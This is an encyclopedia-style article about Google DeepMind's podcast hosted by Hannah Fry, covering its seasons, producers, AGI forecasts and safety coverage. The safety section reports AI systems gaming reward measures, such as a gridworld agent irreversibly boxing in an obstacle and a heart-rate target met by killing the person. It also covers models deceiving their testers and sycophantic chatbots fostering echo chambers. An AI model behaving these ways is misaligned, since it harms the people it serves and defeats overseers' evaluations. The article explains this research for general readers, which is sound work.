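# Google DeepMind: The Podcast, hosted by Hannah Fry

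## What is the podcast, who makes it, and how has it changed since 2019?

*Google DeepMind: The Podcast* is a series about artificial intelligence (AI) that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind commissions and publishes. The mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry has presented it since its launch in August 2019, and most of her guests work at the laboratory. By the end of November 2026 she had made 53 episodes, totalling about 36 hours. It is what the trade calls a branded podcast, a show that an organisation pays for and that covers its own work or market.

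Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged it with Google Brain, the company's other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis argued in *Google DeepMind: Bringing together two world-class AI teams* that a single team with all of Google's computing power would move faster. Hassabis ran the merged laboratory until August 2026 and is now its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads the laboratory as senior vice-president and remains Google's chief AI architect. Pichai and Hassabis announced the changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

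Fry took her doctorate in fluid dynamics at University College London (UCL), where she stayed to study patterns in how people behave in cities, from shopping to riots, and became professor of the mathematics of cities. In January 2025 she moved to Cambridge as its first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics (University of Cambridge, *Hannah Fry joins Cambridge as Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics*). British audiences know her from the BBC, where she co-presents *Curious Cases* on Radio 4 and has made many television documentaries. She wrote about DeepMind's field before she worked for the company, in *Hello World* (2018), a book about the algorithms that affect people's lives. DeepMind put the book on the reading list for the first season's ethics episode.

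### The launch in 2019

People at science festivals, talks and workshops kept asking DeepMind's staff what AI is, what people can use it for, whether it is safe and how to get involved. *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast* (Fildes and Christie, 2019), published on the company's blog on 16 August, announced the series as a way to answer people the staff would never meet in person. The team had spent the previous twelve months choosing topics with Fry.

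Fildes and Christie said that many of the AI podcasts they knew of served a technical audience, so they aimed theirs at curious people with no technical background. They also thought that public discussion focused on the outcomes of AI research, good and bad, and rarely covered how people do it, so they started with "what AI researchers actually do all day". This aim, modest for a company podcast, accounts for much of the first season, in which Fry spends her time with people training robot arms and game-playing programs.

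The team mostly interviewed DeepMind's own staff because colleagues were easier to record and the team could try out ideas on them. Fildes and Christie acknowledged that organisations around the world do AI research, and they asked listeners to write in if they thought the series should look beyond DeepMind. The team's reason is plausible for a company making its first podcast, but much weaker for a show in its fifth year of release. The reading lists in the show notes (the text published with each episode) made up for some of the narrowness. They included, for instance, OpenAI's overview of neural networks and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into biased software in criminal sentencing.

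Would there be a second season? "We honestly don't know!" Fildes and Christie wrote.

### Two seasons of documentary

The first four episodes came out together on 20 August 2019, and the other four followed weekly. Each lasts about half an hour. The show notes, collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Google DeepMind*, list three to five interviewees for every episode except the last, and Fry moves from one to the next as in a radio documentary. In "Life is like a game" she plays StarCraft II, a video game that can require 800 clicks a minute, with help from Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher who used to play it professionally. In "AI, Robot" she visits the robotics laboratory, where mechanical arms are learning to pick up plastic bricks. Kavukcuoglu, then director of research, is the main voice in "Towards the future", which includes a quick tour of the headquarters.

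A few outsiders also appeared, including an eye specialist from Moorfields Eye Hospital and the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler. The production team included a specialist in binaural sound, a recording method that gives headphone listeners a sense of the space around them. Eleni Shaw composed the music with some help from WaveNet, DeepMind's system for generating audio. The season closed with a longer, one-on-one interview between Fry and Hassabis.

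The second season ran from 25 January to 15 March 2022 and followed the same format as the first, with a larger cast. Fry recorded its nine episodes over six months. *DeepMind: The Podcast returns for Season 2* (Fildes, Yousif and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 30 interviews. On DeepMind's page for the show at the time, Fry said, "I've gone back inside the lab". She met robots that their makers had trained at home during lockdown, joined a virtual safari in the Serengeti with researchers who use AI in conservation, and heard WaveNet imitate her voice. The last episode again featured Hassabis.

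The subjects had begun to shift, though. Ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the podcast devoted an episode to language models, which learn to write by processing huge amounts of text. Another episode, with Legg, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with abilities as general as a person's. The nearest equivalent in 2019 was Kavukcuoglu's episode, which was about a "general purpose learning system", according to its notes.

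### How one documentary is built: "A breakthrough unfolds"

The 2022 season opens with an episode about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and what it does in the body depends heavily on that shape. Working out a single protein's shape in the laboratory can take years, and biologists had wanted for half a century to predict it from the chain alone.

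Fry interviews seven people in 39 minutes. Four are from DeepMind: Hassabis, John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, his colleague Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, and Sasha Brown, who also appears in the season's episode on fairness. The other three have uses for protein structures. Charles Mowbray and Monique Wasuna belong to the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit that develops medicines for illnesses the drug industry has largely neglected. John McGeehan, of the University of Portsmouth, studies enzymes that can break down plastic. Listeners therefore hear what AlphaFold could do for medicine from people outside the company. Google DeepMind's *A breakthrough unfolds* (2022) ends with a list of twelve links, from the AlphaFold blog post to a *New Scientist* article about bacteria that eat plastic.

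In these show notes, DeepMind dates the solution of the protein-folding problem to December 2019, a year too early. AlphaFold's decisive result came in 2020, at the fourteenth round of CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. The judges scored its predictions as comparable with laboratory measurements. An earlier version of AlphaFold had won the thirteenth round in December 2018, with the most accurate structure for 25 of 43 proteins, so neither round matches DeepMind's date. The *Nature* headline that DeepMind quotes in the same paragraph, "It will change everything", is also from 2020. The error matters little for the story, but other dates in the show notes are worth checking before use.

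Fry returned to AlphaFold in November 2025, after Hassabis and Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for it. Jumper is the only guest in the 47-minute episode. He has far more time to speak than in 2022, when seven people, including drug developers and an enzyme researcher, shared a shorter episode and could have had little more than five minutes each. The 2025 episode's notes link to DeepMind's AlphaFold page and to *The Thinking Game*, a film that covers the making of the system.

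### The return in 2024

After a gap of 29 months, the show returned on 14 August 2024 as *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, with two episodes. Fry talked to Hassabis in the first and to Douglas Eck, a research director who works on AI and creativity, in the second. Both episodes were filmed and available to watch on YouTube. The earlier seasons had also been on YouTube, but only as audio. The links on the old show page read "Listen on YouTube", while those on the new page read "Watch on YouTube".

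Since then, Fry has usually interviewed one guest in a studio for 40 to 55 minutes, with some exceptions. In November 2024 she recorded at the AI for Science Forum, where the Nobel laureates Paul Nurse, Jennifer Doudna and Jumper took questions from the audience. In July 2025 Paige Bailey, who works with outside developers, spent half an hour showing her how to use Google's creative tools. A conversation about cybersecurity with Four Flynn filled two episodes that October. Several episodes end with a short segment labelled in the timecodes as Fry's reflections. It lasts a little over a minute in the episode with the ethicist Iason Gabriel and about forty seconds in the 2026 episode on weather.

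A filmed conversation is easier to follow up and to release often, which helps explain why 36 of the 53 episodes date from August 2024 or later. It also gives a specialist time to finish an argument. But the documentaries let Fry put different people's accounts side by side and comment between them. With a single guest, she can challenge what they say only through her questions during the conversation or in that last minute.

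The podcast's stated subject widened at the same time. In 2019 the team wanted to show how researchers spend their days. For the renamed show, Google DeepMind listed new questions, including how to create "safe and capable models" and where the industry will be in ten years. By then the lab was making Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and much else, and the show's 2024 guests included people from product teams and public policy as well as research.

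| Release dates | Episodes | Format and length | Main themes | Notable guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August to 17 September 2019 | 8 | Audio documentary, 26–37 minutes | Neuroscience, games, robotics, uses in medicine and energy, ethics | Demis Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu, David Silver, Raia Hadsell |
| 25 January to 15 March 2022 | 9 | Audio documentary, 30–39 minutes | AlphaFold, language models, cooperation, robotics, AGI, fairness | Hassabis, Shane Legg, John Jumper, Pushmeet Kohli |
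| 14 August to 20 December 2024 | 13 | Filmed conversation, 38–54 minutes | Gemini, safety, AI assistants, education, regulation, science | Hassabis, Jeff Dean, Anca Dragan, Iason Gabriel, Oriol Vinyals |
| 10 April to 16 December 2025 | 14 | Filmed conversation, 26–57 minutes | Learning from experience, consciousness, health, robotics, cybersecurity, driverless cars, AGI | Silver, Murray Shanahan, Jumper, Legg, Hassabis |
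| 10 March to 24 November 2026 | 9 | Filmed conversation, 38–54 minutes | AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, AI agents, interpretability, uncertainty, weather, watermarking, AlphaGenome 2, Gemini, neuroscience | Thore Graepel, Neel Nanda, Zoubin Ghahramani, Kavukcuoglu |

The podcast directory Moon FM reproduces the notes for the 2026 episodes. The first, in March, marked ten years since AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Fry discussed the match and its legacy with Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, and Pushmeet Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science work. The podcast resumed in late June with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and in July covered interpretability, research that looks inside a trained model to find out how it produces its outputs. In August Zoubin Ghahramani, who has worked on the mathematics of uncertainty for thirty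 years, discussed why chatbots sound confident when they are wrong.

More episodes came out in the autumn. Peter Battaglia explained how machine learning forecasts the weather, and an October episode covered watermarks, hidden signals that let software recognise AI-made pictures, text and now protein designs. Three more episodes came out within a fortnight in November. One was about AlphaGenome 2, a model that interprets DNA. In another, Fry spoke to Kavukcuoglu on the show for the first time in seven years. He had been director of research in 2019 and was now in charge of the whole laboratory. They talked about Gemini, why he thinks AGI needs real products, and AI systems that improve themselves. The most recent episode, on 24 November, returned to the subject of the first, how AI and brain science inform each other. The 2019 episode was mostly about what the brain could teach people who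 build AI, whereas in the new one Maria Eckstein and Kim Stachenfeld described using AI to study the brain.

Other past guests have left. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Jeff Dean and Vinyals left in 2026 to start a company called Discovery Loop, and that Jumper has joined the rival laboratory Anthropic. Dean was Google's chief scientist when Fry interviewed him in 2024, and Vinyals was then one of the leaders of Gemini. All three guests' episodes are still in the feed with their old job titles.

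### Who makes it

An outside production company, Whistledown, made the first season. Whistledown's *DeepMind: The Podcast* page lists Google as the client, while the episode credits read "Commissioned by DeepMind". David Prest edited both documentary seasons. In 2019, Louisa Field was senior producer, and Amy Racs and Dan Hardoon were producers. Hardoon has been series producer since 2022. He, Shaw and Fry are the three people credited throughout, from the first season to the current list.

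Rami Tzabar, credited in 2024 alongside the company TellTale Studios, took over as editor when the show returned. Emma Yousif commissions and produces the podcast. She was one of four people who signed DeepMind's blog post about the second season, so the podcast's commissioner has also spoken for the company it covers. Filming has expanded the crew, and Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* page now credits a video director, two video editors, a studio manager, and a camera and lighting operator alongside the sound engineers. The page still introduces Fry as a professor at UCL.

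## What has the show said AGI is, and when it will arrive?

Fry has put both questions mainly to two of DeepMind's founders, Legg and Hassabis. Legg's definition of AGI is less demanding than Hassabis's, which partly explains why their predicted dates differ.

### Legg's scale and his test

In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, released on 11 December 2025, Legg, then DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do at least the mental tasks most people can do. If the bar were lower, a system could pass while failing at things we expect anyone to do. Many people would fail a much higher bar, even though we normally consider people generally intelligent.

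Full AGI, the next level, covers the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to invent new theories in physics or write great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is just as general but far exceeds what people can achieve. Legg has tried several times to define ASI more exactly, but says every attempt had some serious problem.

Fry asked whether current systems showed sparks of AGI. Legg replied that they showed "a lot more than sparks", though he did not think they had reached even the minimal level. He said they could speak about 150 languages and knew things about the suburb in New Zealand where he grew up. But they were unreliable at judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away, and at counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. They also could not pick up new skills over months, as a person does in a new job. Legg saw no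 fundamental obstacle to closing these gaps. He said some needed a particular kind of data, while continual learning probably needed a new design, such as a memory that stores new information and later feeds it back into the model's training.

Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. Testers first give the system a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how well people typically do. Failing even one rules the system out. If it passes, a team spends a month or two, or longer, searching for any ordinary cognitive task it cannot do, and may look inside the system. If the team finds none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

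The second stage addresses the objection that developers can build a system to pass any fixed exam. Legg used the same reasoning against other definitions Fry offered, such as the ability to turn \$100,000 into \$1 million. He said many people would struggle to do that, while a trading program might manage it and be able to do nothing else. His own test still depends on judgement, because the testers have to agree on what people can "typically" do. If they find no failure, a different team or one with more time still might.

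The term is older than Legg's definition of it. In its notes to "The road to AGI" (February 2022), which My Podcast Data reproduces, DeepMind called Legg "the man who coined the phrase". Legg gave a more careful history in 2025. He had suggested the name to Ben Goertzel, a former colleague who was planning a book about machines that can do many different things, and he meant it as the name of a field of study. People online soon began to ask when AGI would arrive, but he had not defined it in a way that could answer them. Some years later he learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the term, in a sense close to Legg's present one, in a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology and security. Legg had reinvented the term, and he helped to make it popular.

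### Has Legg's date moved?

In December 2025 Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, though it could be one or five. He confirmed his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028, which he dated to a 2009 blog post. Full AGI would follow three to six years later.

His 2022 answer was slightly different. According to a listener's transcript in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Legg had long given AGI about a 50% chance of arriving "somewhere around 2030-ish" and still thought that reasonable. He added that if it did not come within a decade, it might take three decades or so. Fry said in 2025 that he had been "incredibly consistent" for over ten years, and the dates he gave in 2022 and 2025 do differ by only a couple of years. The comparison is loose, however, because the 2022 date was for AGI in general and the 2025 date was for the lowest level of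 it. A 50% forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because it allows an even chance that minimal AGI will not arrive by the end of 2028.

### The physical argument for superintelligence

Fry also asked whether an AI could ever come up with something like general relativity. Legg thought so. He argued from physics that the human brain is a "mobile processor", while a data centre does not have to be mobile.

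| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 1 million |
| Signal frequency | About 100 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

Legg put the advantage at a million to a hundred million times on all four counts, and the arithmetic supports his estimate. This is a good argument against the idea that the brain is at a physical limit. Brains evolved with slow cells and a small supply of energy, constraints that engineers don't face.

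It is much less clear how much intelligence the extra hardware would add. Nobody has a formula relating watts to intelligence, and in December 2025 models running in huge data centres were still worse at counting lines in a diagram than people, whose brains run on 20 watts. Legg made his forecast conditional on a better understanding of how to build intelligent systems. The ratios can also shrink in practice, because signals in a data centre have further to travel. At Legg's speeds, a signal takes 5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide and one microsecond to cross a building 300 metres long. The trip across the building is 5,000 times quicker, although the signal travels ten million times faster.

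Legg raised another limit, computational complexity, which is how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Because of it, he said, superintelligence might be far beyond people at some things and not much better at others. For example, if each piece added to a puzzle doubles the work, a machine ten million times as fast as a person could handle only about 23 more pieces in the same time, because 23 doublings multiply the work by about eight million.

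### Why Hassabis thinks AGI is possible

Hassabis also makes a more philosophical argument, based on computation. In the episode *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (16 December 2025), he calls the limit of the Turing machine the central question of his life. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, which can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. Hassabis told Fry that nobody has found anything in the universe that is non-computable. Turing proved that some mathematical problems are beyond any such machine, so the claim has to be about physical things, including brains. If a brain is an information-processing system, a computer should in principle be able to do what it does.

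Hassabis named the physicist Roger Penrose as a prominent dissenter. Penrose thinks consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain, and if he is right, ordinary computers will never have it. Hassabis guesses that Penrose is wrong and is working on that basis "until physics shows me otherwise". This is a reasonable working assumption, but it doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive.

Hassabis's goals for AGI have changed little. In 2025, Fry reminded him that he had talked about "root node" problems in their first interview, in September 2019. Solving one of these problems opens the way to solving many others. He cites AlphaFold as proof that AI can solve them, and his next candidates include nuclear fusion and a room-temperature superconductor. Very cheap clean energy, for instance, would make it practical to build desalination plants almost anywhere. But AlphaFold, as Hassabis pointed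 out, is a specialised system. His best example is therefore stronger evidence for the value of AI in science than for the need for AGI.

### What was still missing

By August 2024 Hassabis was calling chatbots "unreasonably effective". They had unexpectedly developed abilities such as conceptual understanding and abstraction. He told Fry the following year that language contains more about the world than he, and perhaps linguists, had expected. But some things are still hard to learn from text, including how objects move and what happens when a robot turns a joint. He therefore considers world models very important, because they learn how scenes behave and can generate them. DeepMind was testing its models on school physics, such as balls rolling down tracks. The results looked right but were not yet accurate enough for robots to rely on.

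His main complaint in December 2025 was that AI systems were inconsistent. The same kind of system that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad made trivial logic mistakes when questions were worded a certain way, and it could not play a decent game of chess. Some causes were mundane. For example, a model may miscount the letters in a word because it processes text in chunks rather than individual letters. A deeper problem was that models that "think" before they answer did not reliably use the time to check their work, and he estimated that progress on this was about halfway. Like Legg, he also said continual learning was missing.

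Fry asked about predictions that scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power, would hit a wall. Hassabis said the returns were diminishing but still well worth the money. He said DeepMind puts about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and he bet that AGI would need both. This view suits a laboratory whose strength is research, and Hassabis said that if the field needs more breakthroughs, he would back his own team to make them.

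In *How to Build the Future*, a later interview available by May 2026, Hassabis still called continual learning unsolved, along with long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has moved much faster. In the March 2022 interview, Hassabis said that in the last stretch before AGI he would want the world's best minds to study the systems and their limits. He said he had told the mathematician Terence Tao that this was "more pressing" than "the Riemann hypothesis or something", referring to an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. In August 2024, according to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that nobody knew how to design a system that could come up with the Riemann hypothesis or invent Go.

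On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had confirmed it.

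A mathematician working with an AI solved the problem less than five years after Hassabis wanted Tao to put it aside to prepare for AGI. The proof does not contradict Hassabis's 2024 remark, which was about coming up with the hypothesis, as Riemann did. One of the signs of approaching AGI that Hassabis listed in 2022 was a system "coming up with its own problem that it wants to solve", and a proof of somebody else's conjecture does not meet that test. Another sign was an original idea, and the proof is a much stronger candidate for that.

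The result is also hard to place on Legg's scale. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is the sort of exceptional feat he reserves for full AGI, but a system could do it and still fail his test for minimal AGI on some everyday task. Legg partly expected this, telling Fry that while the ordinary gaps were closing, AI would reach professional level and beyond in areas such as coding and mathematics. Those two might advance faster because, as Hassabis explained, a computer can verify the answers, so a system can produce almost unlimited training data for itself. His complaint about consistency concerned ordinary questions, most of which have no such automatic check.

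### Experience and products

Silver wants AI to learn from the results of its own actions in the rest of life too. In "Is Human Data Enough?" (April 2025), he contrasts today's "era of human data", in which models learn from what people have written, with an "era of experience", in which they learn by acting and seeing what happens. He cites AlphaZero as evidence, because it taught itself Go, chess and shogi without studying human games and surpassed the systems that had started from human games.

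In the 2022 episode on AGI, Raia Hadsell, then DeepMind's director of robotics, objected that most of life, unlike a game, has no score, and asked where the reward would come from. Silver replied that almost any reward might do in a complex enough environment, but admitted that he could not guarantee it. By 2025 he had a more specific answer, in which a person states a goal, such as getting healthier, and the system chooses what to measure in pursuit of it, perhaps resting heart rate. The system then changes those measurements as the person reports back.

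Fry immediately objected that the lowest possible heart rate is zero. Silver proposed more feedback, since the person would start to feel uncomfortable and say so, and added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. The method can work when things go wrong slowly enough for somebody to complain, but it is much less reassuring when the first mistake is irreversible.

Hassabis puts the steps in a different order. He told Fry that today's models resemble AlphaGo, which started from human games and added a search for good moves. He would first make that approach reliable and only then try to build something like AlphaZero, which discovers knowledge for itself.

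Kavukcuoglu argues for real products, according to the November 2026 notes on Moon FM, whereas Hassabis originally planned to keep the technology in the laboratory for longer. Products do expose a system to tasks that no researcher thought to set, which is close to what Silver wants. The episode's other big topic is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation. If that happens, any forecast that assumes research at a human pace will put AGI too late. A shortage of something else, such as computing power, may slow the process.

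### The dates side by side

Hassabis has brought his forecast forward a good deal. In 2022 he said he "wouldn't be super surprised" to see AGI in the next decade or two, and in 2024 he said much the same about the next decade. In December 2025 he gave DeepMind's timeline as five to ten years. The earlier statements are softer, since not being surprised by something is different from expecting it.

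The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that Hassabis later shortened his forecast. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, also gives two to three years as his latest forecast.

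| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Legg | 50% chance by "2030-ish" | About 2030 |
| March 2022 | Hassabis | Not surprising in the next decade or two | 2032–2042 |
| August 2024 | Hassabis | Not surprising in the next decade | By 2034 |
| December 2025 | Legg | Minimal AGI: 50% chance by 2028 | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Legg | Full AGI: three to six years after minimal | 2031–2034 |
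| December 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis, at Stanford | Three to five years | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis, to the *Wall Street Journal* | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Most of the founders' apparent disagreement in December 2025 comes from their different definitions of AGI. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is close to Legg's full AGI, and the two gave nearly the same years for that. Hassabis has since moved the latest year in his range six years earlier in ten months. He now expects the more demanding kind of AGI at about the time for which Legg gave even odds on the easier kind.

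### Jobs and the economy

Legg does not expect the biggest disruption in the next few years. In his episode, he describes AI gradually turning from a useful tool into something that does a large share of valuable work, in some fields sooner than others. For example, he says a company that once needed 100 software engineers may need 20 with advanced AI tools. This assumes that the company wants no more software than before. If cheaper software led it to want five times as much, it would still need all 100 engineers.

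Fry asked about the other 80, and about graduates who were already finding it harder to get entry-level work. Legg answered by describing which jobs he thinks will last longer. He considers plumbers fairly safe, because robots cannot yet do the work and will at first cost more than a person. His rule of thumb is that if people can do a job entirely over the internet with an ordinary laptop, advanced AI will be able to do some of it. That puts some of the best-paid work at risk, including merger law, finance and machine learning. He made an exception for work in which the particular person matters, such as being an influencer.

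"That leaves a lot of people though, doesn't it?" Fry said. Legg had no plan to offer. He wants specialists in every field to work on the question, and he had told the heads of Britain's Russell Group universities that every department should ask what AGI means for its subject. He thinks many experts judge AI by something they tried a year ago, and that members of the public often see its abilities more clearly. In the longer run, he doubts that people will still be able to earn a living by working. He thinks the economy should produce far more, so the question is how to distribute it.

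Hassabis compares the change to the Industrial Revolution, but ten times bigger and ten times faster. He repeated the comparison at Stanford in June 2026 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Ten times faster means a century of change in a decade, but he does not say how he measures "bigger". He told Fry that industrialisation eventually brought modern medicine and lower child mortality, but also put people out of work, and societies had to create institutions such as trade unions in response. They had roughly a century to do so. He worries that today's institutions are too fragmented to manage in five or ten years.

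He thinks universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, may be part of the answer, but regards it as an add-on to the present system. He was more interested in letting communities vote with credits on what to build, such as a playground or an extra classroom. People whose past choices had turned out well would get more influence next time. That might reward good judgement, but votes would no longer be equal, and somebody would have to decide which choices had turned out well. He added that even if everybody were better off, many people get their sense of purpose from their jobs and from providing for their families.

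## How does the show explain AI safety and ethics?

About 13 of the 53 episodes have safety, ethics, security or regulation as a main subject. This count is based on the show notes reproduced by My Podcast Data and Moon FM, and includes any episode whose summary or timecodes list one of these as a topic. "AI, Robot", "Speaking of intelligence" and Hassabis's 2024 interview are borderline because they also cover many other topics. The count leaves out Legg's December 2025 episode, in which he sets out a detailed safety proposal, because its notes contain only links and credits.

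| Year | Episodes | On safety, ethics, security or regulation | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | 2 | Safe use of robots; bias and misuse |
| 2022 | 9 | 2 | Harms from language models; fairness |
| 2024 | 13 | 4 | Responsible development; alignment; AI assistants; regulation |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 | Cybersecurity, in two parts |
| 2026 | 9 | 3 | Interacting agents; interpretability; watermarks |

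### Robots, bias and toxic text

In "AI, Robot" (August 2019), Fry's guests included Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, two DeepMind safety researchers. Both had worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small computer worlds in which a program earns points it can see, while a second, hidden score measures what the researchers actually want. In one of them, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays permanently. The visible score doesn't account for this, so the program loses no points, but its hidden score falls. Fry raised the same problem with Silver in 2025, when she pointed out that the lowest possible heart rate is zero. A program told only to minimize someone's heart rate could therefore meet its target by killing them.

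Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021. He resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic.

The other early episodes were about harms that people could already see. The reading list for "AI for everyone" (September 2019) included ProPublica's investigation of sentencing software, which is a good introduction to why fairness is hard to define. ProPublica found that the software wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The makers replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both claims can be true, because if one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, a score that satisfies the makers' test will generally give a high-risk rating to a larger share of that group's members who don't reoffend. Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of fairness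 matters more.

"Fair for all" (March 2022) dealt with both bias and misuse, which need different remedies. DeepMind's reading list for the episode included an article about a tool that turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man, and another about software that its makers said could identify gay people from their faces. Better training data might fix the first tool, but greater accuracy would make the second more dangerous.

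Geoffrey Irving and Laura Weidinger appeared in "Speaking of intelligence" (January 2022), an episode about language models. Weidinger had recently led a survey of 21 risks from such models, including discrimination, leaks of private information and misinformation. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, another DeepMind paper on the reading list, reported that filters made the models' output less toxic by an automatic measure, but also made the models worse at handling text about minorities or in their dialects. Irving later joined the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and became its chief scientist.

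### Testing for danger

By 2024 the show was also covering dangers that had not yet appeared. In "AI Safety...Ok Doomer" (August 2024), Fry talked to Anca Dragan, who led DeepMind's work on safety and alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, in keeping with acceptable values. Among other things, Fry asked how to prevent existential threats, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

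DeepMind recommended two of its own documents with the episode. The first, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. The original version covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy and AI research itself. DeepMind planned to test its models each time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training. If a model was nearing a threshold, DeepMind would guard it more closely against theft or restrict its use. The second document, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, describes trials of such tests on the first Gemini models. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but saw early signs of some.

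Legg described the same approach to Fry in December 2025. He said that testers try to trick or force a model into helping with a bioweapon or a hacking attack, and the company chooses its precautions based on how capable the model proves to be. It may decide not to release the model.

These tests can only show what testers manage to draw out of a model. In his August 2024 interview, Hassabis said deception was the first dangerous ability he would test for, because a model that can deceive its testers makes the other results unreliable. He also said nobody knows how to contain an AGI smarter than people, although ordinary isolation should be enough for the systems that come before it. He was wary of letting anyone download the most capable models, since a company can cut off a customer who misuses its service but can't take back a downloaded model. He suggested releasing models about a year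 behind the best ones.

Even people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe disagree about how likely one is. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from ours. Wiblin notes that most people in the field think this is probable without a massive effort to prevent it. Shah also described a more mundane obstacle. A released model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly interfere with other requirements.

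In December 2024, Fry interviewed Nicklas Lundblad, DeepMind's director of public policy, about regulation. He favoured adaptable rules based on evidence and aimed at reducing harm. Hassabis had expressed a similar view in August, proposing to strengthen existing rules in fields such as health and transport, test the most capable models, and wait a couple of years before regulating more specifically. He argued that a law written five years earlier would have covered a quite different technology.

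That is a fair warning against detailed rules about how AI works, but it is much less persuasive against rules that don't depend on a system's design, such as a duty to test powerful models and report the results. Waiting for evidence is sensible when harms are small and frequent, but evidence of an irreversible harm would come too late.

### Assistants and attachment

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher on DeepMind's ethics team, discussed AI assistants on the show in November 2024. These assistants act for their users as well as answering their questions. *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024) had described a possible world in which millions of assistants deal with one another on people's behalf. Gabriel told Fry that the work took almost two years. The team asked economists, sociologists, privacy researchers and others what their fields would look like in such a world.

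About seven minutes of the conversation are on anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as if it were human. In Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), an edited text of the interview, Gabriel said that some human likeness is useful because most people would rather talk to an assistant than type instructions. The danger is that they forget they are talking to a machine. He cited evidence that AI companions improve people's sense of wellbeing and help them rehearse difficult conversations. Some of this evidence comes from users' own reports, which are weak because people who dislike a companion are likely to stop using it. His team's conditions were that the relationship should be good for the user's long-term health and should not undermine their autonomy. He was firm that the AI should not "actually pretend to be human".

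Fry returned to the subject with Hassabis in December 2025, asking about people who talk to chatbots so much that they radicalise themselves. He agreed that overly flattering systems had created harmful echo chambers. DeepMind had tried to give Gemini 3 the personality of a friendly scientist, who would disagree if a user said the earth was flat. Users could make it funnier or briefer, but its core personality would stay the same for everyone. He said the balance is delicate because people also want support for their ideas.

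Gabriel's broader idea was that alignment involves four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant can fail by serving one of them in a way that harms another. For example, it might help its user cheat a stranger, or keep the user talking because that makes money for the developer. This standard is more demanding than doing what the user asks. The idea takes up less than three minutes of the full episode and does not appear in the Google Workspace text.

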